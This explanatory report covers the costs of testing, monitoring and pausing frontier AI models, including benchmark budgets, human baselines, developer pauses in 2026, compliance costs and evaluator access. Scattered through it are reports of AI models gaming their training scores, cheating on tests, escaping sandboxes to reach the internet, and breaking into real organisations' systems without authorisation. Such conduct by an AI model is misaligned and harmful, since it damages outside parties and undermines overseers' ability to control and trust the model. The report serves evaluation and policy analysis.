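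Some business customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their prompts and answers. A classifier can still work, because it checks the text while the model is producing it. Anthropic's probe, for example, needs to carry only a single running score from one token to the next. But a developer that deletes conversations can't look for patterns over several weeks or return to old records when it learns of a new kind of attack. Anthropic could review its old test runs only because it had kept the records.

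If the contract allows it, the developer could count the alarms for each account without keeping the text. The count would show that something may be wrong, but it would give an investigator little evidence of what. Privacy commitments can also prevent a developer from sharing records with outsiders who want to check its monitoring. Companies, especially hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to demand these terms, so requiring all developers to keep everything would exclude some legitimate uses or weaken the protection of sensitive data.

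The developer of an open-weight model may have nothing to monitor, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers without sending prompts or answers through the developer's systems. Users can also leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to remove its refusals. One participant in CAISI's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

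Companies that host open-weight models for customers can monitor their own services, and websites can watch for harmful material or suspicious agents that reach them. But each would see only a small part of what people do with a given model, and a determined user can avoid the hosts by running it privately. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw after publishing the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one.

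## What does it cost to test a frontier model?

Testing costs recur with every new version of a model, unlike monitoring costs, which grow with use. Testing takes computing power to run the model, people to prepare and check the tests, sometimes special materials, and calendar time. Most published cost figures cover a single test, so anyone who wants the total for a release has to piece it together.

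### Computing

The price of a test varies enormously because the tester pays for every token the model reads or writes. In a simple question-and-answer test, the model reads a question and writes an answer, but a model tested as an agent may take dozens of steps, each of which uses more tokens.

Testing a model on short tasks can be very cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, estimates that running its 40 tasks five times each would cost about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices for larger benchmarks in June 2026. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, depending on the model. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the price ranged from $122 for GPT-5.5 to $1,305 for a Claude model. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of testing a frontier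 model on 405 investigations of natural disasters at more than $2,500.

Harder tasks cost far more per attempt. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce the results of 20 research papers. One pass costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a second model to grade the work, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows $300 and 72 hours for each attempt.

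| Test | One pass with one model | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Construction finance, 40 tasks five times each | $35–57 | Less than $0.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | $715–935 | $1.40–1.90 |
| Natural disasters, 405 tasks | More than $2,500 | More than $6 |
| PaperBench, 20 papers | About $9,500 | About $475 |
| Erdős problems, 68 problems | About $20,000 | About $300 |

Testers can keep costs down by limiting a model's budget, but the limit also affects the result. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each Erdős problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more. Each successful attempt on those three cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Across all attempts, Epoch spent over $220,000, about 11 times the cost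 of the original run. Epoch doesn't count the extra solutions towards Astra's score because the attempts didn't follow the same rules.

Programming benchmarks often cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In Epoch's own MirrorCode benchmark, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600.

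### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants to test one version of a model for one kind of danger, such as hacking. It has 200 tasks and runs each one five times, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It uses four configurations: two sets of tools, each with and without safeguards. At $20 a run, the computing costs

200 tasks × 5 repeats × 4 configurations × $20 = $80,000

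All four numbers are assumptions, but $20 is a plausible price. It is twice the average for AISI's hacking runs at 50 million tokens and a small fraction of the price of reproducing a research paper. The total rises quickly when the developer changes the plan:

| Plan | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| The budget above | $80,000 |
| Ten repeats instead of five | $160,000 |
| Longer tasks, at $100 a run | $400,000 |
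| Six versions of the model instead of one | $480,000 |
| All three changes together | $4.8 million |

A model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45% on that task, by the same formula that applies to clean safety trials. More repeats also show how consistent a model is. A Hugging Face article cites a customer-service test in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. The same article estimates that running one large comparison of nine models eight times instead of once would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000.

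The tools and instructions around a model affect both its score and the cost of testing it. *DecisionBench* (2026) compared 11 models on three benchmarks under five conditions. The 165 combinations cost $8,824, even though most of the tasks were short. Hugging Face reports a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. A more expensive set-up doesn't always score higher. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

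The cost of a test can grow faster than the length of the task, because an agent usually rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 50-step run reads about 1.3 million tokens in total, and a 100-step run reads about 5 million, almost four times as many. In *CFAgentBench*, about 97% of the tokens were input. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently read, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

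A developer can't easily avoid paying to test new versions of a model. It may test several versions during training, then the release candidate, then the same model after adding safeguards or fixing a fault. It can save money by running only part of the test on the earlier versions. But if it retrains the model after the final test, it no longer has a full result for the model it releases.

### Why haven't falling prices helped?

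Token prices have generally fallen, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen even more clearly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used price records from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified. For the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year.

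Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Record-setting models were larger and wrote much longer reasoning before they answered. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the cost of getting that score rises tenfold.

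Safety testers mostly face the rising cost, because they need to know what the newest model can do with a generous budget. The drop in the cost of last year's performance doesn't help them much.

The range of 3 to 18 is not a forecast for every test. Each trend depends on a handful of points because few models set a record on any one benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues looked at all models, not only record holders, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant. Their data also left out newer agent benchmarks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

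Redwood Research argues that AI agents cost more to run because they now complete longer tasks, and that their cost relative to human labour hasn't risen. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time. That is cheap for an employer, but a tester pays it without saving a salary. A 16-hour task costs $2,400 in human labour at $150 an hour, so 3% is $72 a run. Running 200 such tasks five times in each of four configurations would cost $288,000.

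### People

Some tests need people to do the same tasks as the model. METR's time horizon measure depends on how long each task takes a skilled person. *Think Fast* (2026) describes how METR collected these times for HCAST, a set of 189 tasks that provides many of the tasks in its current test. 140 skilled people made 563 attempts, with the same instructions as the AI agents and in a similar environment.

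Not every paid attempt produces a usable time. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's paper on time horizons, reported 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded.

Long tasks are the most useful for testing the best models, but also the most expensive to time. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the other 26. The earlier, smaller set had measured times for 6 such tasks, so METR has added long tasks faster than it has found people to complete them.

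Filling the gap would cost roughly $140,000 if three people attempt each of the 26 tasks and each attempt takes 12 hours on average. That is 936 hours of work at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled labour in a different study, as The Decoder reports. If only 51% of attempts succeed, as in the original paper, getting three usable completion times per task would cost about $275,000. The real figure could be higher, because people are probably more likely to fail or give up on longer tasks. But METR would pay this only once for each set of tasks, and could reuse the times for every later model until the tasks became too easy.

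Other work has to be repeated for each model. METR first has to get access to the model, then use a small set of practice tasks to learn how it behaves and choose suitable tools. It then runs each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalises the scores.

For the illustrative budget, suppose that 5% of the 4,000 runs look suspicious and two people each spend half an hour on every suspicious run. The review would take 200 hours, or $30,000 at the same hourly rate. A model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would need much more review.

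### Materials

Most software tests need little beyond computers, but computing can still be a large part of the bill. In MLE-bench, an agent trains machine-learning models for 75 data-science competitions and may use a graphics processor for 24 hours on each. One pass takes 1,800 processor hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it costs about $5,500, including the agent's tokens.

Serious hacking tests can cost much more because they may require information about zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit zero-days. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North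 Korean governments.

Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, many times the $80,000 for computing. They could also lose their value quickly, because if the evaluator tells the software's maker about a flaw, the maker can fix it, and the task no longer measures whether a model can find something unknown. But its users remain exposed if the evaluator doesn't report the flaw.

One frontier developer suggested to Canal that it would be cheaper to let the developer's model look for new flaws on the open internet. This would save the purchase price but put the risk on the owners of real systems. Few testers could defend saving money this way after the breaches of 2026.

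### Time

A tester with enough money can shorten some tests by running many agents at once. *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive simulations from videos, estimates that nine agents would need a combined 1,044 hours to complete its 222 tasks, or more than six weeks if the runs were done one after another. *DecisionBench* fitted about 1,430 hours of model time into 11 days by running tasks in parallel.

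Other delays are harder to shorten. METR says that its 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check the results. Some single runs are also very long. The $2,600 MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, so adding more computers in parallel would not have fitted it into a one-week test.

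Outside evaluators often have less time than this. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They may also have to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it. If each of the 4,000 runs in the illustrative budget takes two hours and the limit allows 20 at a time, the test takes 400 hours, or almost 17 days without a break. In the four days SecureBio had with Astra, a tester under that limit could finish fewer than a quarter of the runs, however much money it had.

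Experiments with people in a laboratory take longer still. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of practical work needed to produce a virus. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and they published the results in February 2026.

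In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have helped with parts of the work.

This trial gives more direct evidence about real-world danger than a written biology test, because it measures what people can do in a laboratory. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers would need more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A larger trial would need more laboratory space, supervisors and supplies, and probably more time.

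Developers had also replaced the models by the time the results appeared. Between the end of the laboratory work and publication, METR added models including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to its list of time horizons. The trial can still serve as a baseline for later trials, but it can't show how much help a 2026 model would give.

### Who can afford it?

For a large developer, the computing is a small expense. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. The illustrative $80,000 is about 0.1% of that, and even the $4.8 million version is only 5% to 10%. A developer can also use its own machines without paying a provider's profit margin, start before anyone outside has access, and run thousands of tests at once. The main burden may be that testing ties up computers and staff that could otherwise work on training or serve customers, and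 each extra week of it can delay a release.

A university group usually pays the public price. According to Hugging Face, one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and comparing six models on PaperBench with three repeats would cost over $150,000. A group with $100,000 a year for computing could cover the illustrative budget once, which would test one version of one model for one kind of danger. A non-profit with more money would still have to choose which models to test. METR warns that its capacity is limited and that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

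Some researchers cut costs by using ordinary subscriptions instead of paying by the token. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents respond to replayed world events, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on subscriptions that cost about $220 a month each, and estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. But ordinary subscriptions cover only models that the developer has already released, so they don't help with testing before release.

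Free access from the developer can reduce an outside evaluator's costs, but it also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it is testing. The evaluator still needs people, materials and time.

Gundlach and colleagues say the high cost of testing has contributed to the rise of private testing firms, which can afford to test many models but share only some of their data. Outsiders who can't afford to repeat a test have to rely on the result from the developer or firm that ran it.

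### Cheaper ways to test

The simplest way to cut the cost of testing is to use fewer tasks. This works very well for question-and-answer tests, where many questions distinguish between models in much the same way. Hugging Face cites studies that used 100 to 200 times less computing and still ranked models in nearly the same order. One study replaced a set of 14,000 questions with 100 and kept the error to about 2%.

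Agent tests offer smaller savings because each task is long and results vary more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines a method that keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. Hugging Face reports that this method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little change in the ranking. That would reduce the illustrative $80,000 to between about $23,000 and $40,000.

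But a safety test is usually meant to find dangerous new abilities rather than to rank models. The method removes the tasks that almost no earlier model could solve, which are the ones most likely to reveal such abilities. A developer could add them back, but they are often the longest and most expensive tasks.

Shi and colleagues propose stopping runs early. Their program, EarlyEval, learns from records of past runs which patterns of behaviour usually lead to success or failure. An agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error, for example, will probably fail. The program checks each new run after every step, stops the run once it can predict the outcome with enough confidence, and records the predicted result as the score.

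On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens. The agents' scores changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and the ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same. If the price fell in proportion to the tokens, the illustrative budget would drop to about $55,000. A less cautious setting removed 63% of the steps, but the average error rose to 4.1 points.

The errors matter more when a single success is important. At the cautious setting, EarlyEval stopped 14.4% of runs because it predicted they would fail, and 96.7% of those predictions were correct. In 4,000 similar runs, it would stop about 576, including about 19 that would have succeeded. At the less cautious setting, it would miss about 146 successes. Missing them might hardly affect a model's average score, but in a hacking test each one could be a working attack.

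Stopping a run early also hides what the agent would have done next. An agent that has failed by normal means may start looking for a forbidden way to score or a way out of the test environment, as some did in the summer of 2026. Tests of behaviour therefore have to include the later part of the run.

EarlyEval needs completed runs from other agents on the same benchmark, so it can't help with a test that nobody has run before. It may also misjudge a new model that solves a task in an unfamiliar way. In one experiment on command-line tasks, Shi and colleagues left out all earlier runs that used the same agent software. At the setting they recommended for that experiment, only 69% of the runs that EarlyEval stopped and labeled as successes were real successes. They intend the method for comparing versions during development and say that final scores should come from complete runs.

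Another option is to make each task easier to run. OpenAI built a version of PaperBench that checks the agent's code without running it. This cuts the cost of the agent's work by half and the cost of grading by 85%, but it doesn't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

Sharing test records could save money without making the tests less thorough. Several groups often pay to run the same models on the same tasks, then publish only a final score. Hugging Face argues that if they published the full records in a common format, others could study them without paying to run the tests again. Its article promotes one such format, so Hugging Face has an interest in the idea, but the saving is real for models that are already public. The saving is smaller for a new model because nobody has tested it yet. Publishing the records of dangerous tasks could help attackers, and could put the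 answers into the training data of later models.

A developer can combine these methods by comparing versions during development with a small set of tasks and early stopping, then running the full test on the version it plans to release. It can save more by raising the token limit only on tasks where success rates are still rising at the current limit. For the six versions in the illustrative budget, five cheaper tests at $20,000 each and one full test at $80,000 would cost $180,000, instead of $480,000 for six full tests. But the cheaper tests could miss a dangerous ability in one of the five earlier versions, which may already be running inside the company.

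## What do delay, compliance and failure cost?

Failing to detect a dangerous ability in an AI system can cost far more than the test that would have found it. But stopping work to deal with one is also expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026.

### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of the interruptions before September. OpenAI's second pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came later in September.

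| When | What the developer held back | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of a training run for Claude Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its scores | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | About a month |
| April to early summer | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and stopped most new features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | Until each team met set criteria |
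| July and August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | It was securing its research systems | Two weeks |
| Summer, until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted stronger evidence of alignment and safeguards | Several weeks |
| August | Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training tasks | Claude had broken into real systems during tests | Several weeks for the training tasks |
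| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models | An agent had reached the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests | No new date given |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had interrupted development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had committed in its own framework to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" level, and it had concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause.

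OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. As a rough estimate, using assumed figures rather than OpenAI's, a developer that left 100,000 processors idle for two weeks, at $2 an hour each, would lose about $67 million. If it could give 60% of them other work, the loss would fall to about $27 million.

Some costs continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of training and internal use takes computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce its output. If half of a training run's computing is inference, monitoring adds about 10% to the run's total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

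The second pause had a clearer result. OpenAI used it to have teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They have since released one, so other companies also benefited from OpenAI's pause.

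Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI as well as a research delay, because the company had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. One improvement was that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence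 against the risk of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic argued in August that it had no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company later disclosed in a post that it had slowed parts of its work. Anthropic announced in the same post that it had separately reassigned 150 engineers from early April, before the July incidents came to light. Most teams had met the criteria for returning by early summer. At an assumed $400,000 a year per engineer, three months of their time would cost $15 million, and the features they didn't build may have been worth more.

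Delay also harms people outside the company. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, because defenders use such models to find and repair flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction could "slow patching" and push people towards less transparent workarounds. A developer's own caution can have a similar but milder effect. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including defensive security and long agent tasks unrelated to hacking.

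### The argument against stopping alone

A developer that pauses also has to consider what its competitors will do in the meantime. Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for severe risks, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

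The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, not only on Anthropic. If one stops while others continue with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore promises only what it expects to do regardless of what others do, and lists stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Some further commitments apply only when it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

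A simple game shows why this is hard to escape. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause. The invented numbers below measure how well the first developer does, and the same numbers apply to the second with the roles reversed.

| | The competitor continues | The competitor pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer continues | 5 | 10 |
| The developer pauses | 2 | 8 |

The developer does better by continuing, whether the competitor continues (5 rather than 2) or pauses (10 rather than 8). The competitor reasons the same way, so both continue and each gets 5. Each would have got 8 if both had paused.

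In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives reasons besides competition. It says its danger thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. That makes it hard to persuade anyone else to stop. The company could implement the protections for its earlier danger level at reasonable cost, but some protections for later levels may be impossible for any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

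The competitive argument is strongest for long pauses. A company that stops for a year may well lose its position, but OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks and then for 11 days, and still released Astra between the two pauses. The argument is also weaker for dangers that a developer alone creates. If its sandbox leaks, people outside the company are safer once it repairs the leak, whatever its competitors do. A company that would lose business from a pause is also a poor judge of whether the pause would be pointless. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives each a reason to protect its release dates. Anthropic itself said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

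A joint slowdown would change developers' incentives, provided each developer could check that the others were complying. Anthropic says it wants "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, so a lawful mechanism would probably require governments to take part. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has likewise called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

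Weak tests are part of the case for slowing down. In its September analysis of its own incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it cites the unsettled science of such testing as one reason to support coordinated pacing. If a developer can't rely on tests to know when to stop, taking more time at each step gives it a chance to learn from smaller failures. But a slowdown that competitors can't verify would leave a careful developer in the position Anthropic fears, slowing down while its competitors may not. Verification is difficult because a data centre that has stopped training one model may look much the same from outside as one that is training another.

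### The price of compliance

Legal duties also cost money, and official estimates usually multiply the hours each duty takes by an hourly wage. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so these figures can't be used to estimate what a frontier developer pays.

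American state laws raise a different difficulty because large developers already did much of the required work voluntarily. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar model. Anthropic, for instance, says it meets such requirements through public documents, including a compliance framework, and it plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months under its own policy.

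A law costs a company only what the company spends because of it. If a developer would have spent $10 million on safety reports anyway and spends $11 million under the law, the law costs it $1 million. Counting the whole safety budget would give eleven times the true cost. To credibly estimate the cost of the state laws, researchers would need to know what each company would have done without them, which outsiders can't observe. Companies also have a stake in the estimate, since one that opposes a law can describe all its safety work as compliance, while a supporter can describe the same work as good practice.

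The costs also divide into fixed and variable ones. A company pays the fixed costs once a year however many models it has, for example to write a framework, keep lawyers informed and maintain a way to report incidents. The variable costs, such as tests and documents, recur with each model. Suppose the fixed part is $3 million a year and each model adds $1 million:

| Company | Annual revenue | Models a year | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
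|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | 1 | $4 million | 20% |
| Medium | $500 million | 2 | $5 million | 1% |
| Large | $20 billion | 6 | $9 million | 0.045% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any large fixed cost. Duties that a large developer would hardly notice could put a small one out of business. SB 53 avoids this by applying its most extensive duties only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

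The computing threshold alone excludes most small firms because reaching it is so expensive. A processor that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, and a company that can spend that much on one model can probably afford $4 million for compliance. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers, and suggests that one risk analysis could cover a whole category of models, which would reduce the variable cost.

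But the thresholds can miss dangerous models, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities and safeguards, not on its developer's revenue. A small company that finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model could stay below both limits.

### Who paid for the failures?

Developers paid some of the costs of the 2026 incidents. Experts told Fortune in August that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach, Forlini reports. That estimate excludes staff, lawyers and the rebuilding of its research systems. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026), and so lost the benefit of the money it had spent training it.

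Others paid too, although few of their costs have a published price:

| Who bore the cost | What it involved |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investigation, rebuilt research systems, permanent monitoring, delayed training, a deactivated model |
| Anthropic | Investigation, new monitoring, halted tests and training tasks |
| Hugging Face and four other services | Break-ins to investigate and repair |
| More than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified | Checks for damage after unauthorised activity by its agents |
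| Outside evaluators | Interrupted work and stricter rules for their test environments |
| Customers | Later releases and more interruptions |

The organisations in the fourth row matter most for the economics because they hadn't chosen to take part in a test and earned nothing from the models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had told them about incidents found in a broad review of its models' activity. Some may have needed only an hour to confirm that nothing had happened, while others may have had to replace credentials or rebuild systems.

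Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor every run and to have the model try to escape the sandbox before each evaluation. This adds work for evaluators who are already short of staff and time.

### When does prevention pay?

The following example is illustrative. A developer can spend $20 million on a testing and monitoring programme that makes a $5 billion loss less likely. The programme pays if the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the cost:

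reduction × $5 billion > $20 million

Dividing both sides by $5 billion gives 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If the programme cuts the chance of the loss from 3% to 2.6%, it breaks even.

But the developer may not bear the whole loss. If it paid only a tenth, $500 million, and third parties paid the rest, the programme would have to cut the probability by 4 percentage points for the developer to break even.

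| Share of the loss the developer bears | Reduction needed for the programme to pay |
|---|---|
| All | 0.4 percentage points |
| Half | 0.8 percentage points |
| A tenth | 4 percentage points |
| A hundredth | 40 percentage points |

Suppose that the programme would cut the probability by 2 percentage points. Society avoids an expected loss of $100 million for $20 million, a gain of $80 million. The developer avoids an expected loss of only $10 million, so it is $10 million worse off after paying for the programme. Even a careful and honest company would therefore reject the programme if it looked only at its own accounts. This is the main economic reason to expect companies to test less than society would choose. Liability, insurance and regulation can help by making the developer bear more of the loss or by requiring the programme directly.

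Nobody knows the most important input to this calculation, which is how much the programme reduces the probability of failure. The figure of 2 percentage points is a guess. If the true reduction is 0.2 points, the programme saves society $10 million and isn't worth its cost, but if it is 10 points, the saving is $500 million. When the failure is rare, test results rarely settle which figure is right. Testing also reduces the probability of failure only if someone acts on the results.

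Delay can account for most of the cost. If the programme also postpones a release, costing the developer $200 million in profit, the total rises to $220 million and the break-even point for a developer that bears the whole loss rises from 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. The figure may be lower for society, since a competitor may make some of the sales instead. But society also loses the good the model would have done, including helping defenders find flaws.

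The calculation fails for the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for a $500 billion disaster, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a loss that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. There is also no agreed price for a catastrophe that kills many people. However, the damage to a developer's reputation may be greater than its legal bill would indicate, since customers, investors and staff can leave after an incident even if no court orders the company to pay. That risk may partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did as much as they did.

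### Start early, or wait for proof?

Because little is known about the probabilities, developers and governments have to choose safeguards before they can show which ones are worth the money. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the best-known case for starting with imperfect ones. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues that the nuclear industry can quantify its risks because it concentrates on a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core. The dangers from AI are much broader and vaguer, and many involve systems that don't exist yet, so risk management of the same quality could take decades to develop.

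He therefore opposes both delaying AI until risk management is mature and delaying regulation while AI development continues without restrictions. He thinks companies should develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. His main examples are "if-then" commitments, such as the danger thresholds and matching safeguards in developers' own safety frameworks. He asks critics to judge a company less by how rigorous its first version is and more by how often it revises that version and whether it resolves the questions left open. In his view, policymakers should encourage this process rather than impose detailed rules.

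A company that is free to improve its own safety rules can also remove one that has become expensive, and Anthropic's policy shows both. It went through five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. The early versions prompted the company to build its classifiers for weapons-related requests, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But the fifth version dropped the promise to pause.

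Supporters of binding checks also object that iteration relies on learning from failures, which may harm other people. Anthropic added a test with a misconfigured, unsolvable hacking task only after its models had broken into real organisations. In August 2026, Representative Ted Lieu argued for binding rules on similar grounds, saying models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. According to his office, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. That requirement is more modest than prescribing particular tests, and it doesn't depend on a mature science of evaluation.

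The two camps are closer than they first appear. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad methods and late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 responds by making disclosure and incident reporting compulsory while leaving companies free to revise their methods. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. That goes further than SB 53, because the third parties would need some power to act on their verdicts. They would also need to see enough of a developer's evidence to judge its argument.

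## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

How much an outsider needs to see depends on the claim being checked. Anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses a certain request, but checking whether the developer rewarded the model for deceiving people requires access to training records. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

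### What each kind of access can establish

| What the evaluator can use | What it can help to check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the released system refuses a type of request | What the model can do without its filters |
| A private connection to several versions, with filters off and written reasoning visible | Whether the model can do a dangerous task when testers try hard to get it to | Whether the model held back |
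| The model's internals, and permission to retrain it | Whether it recognises tests without saying so, or hides an ability | How it came to behave that way |
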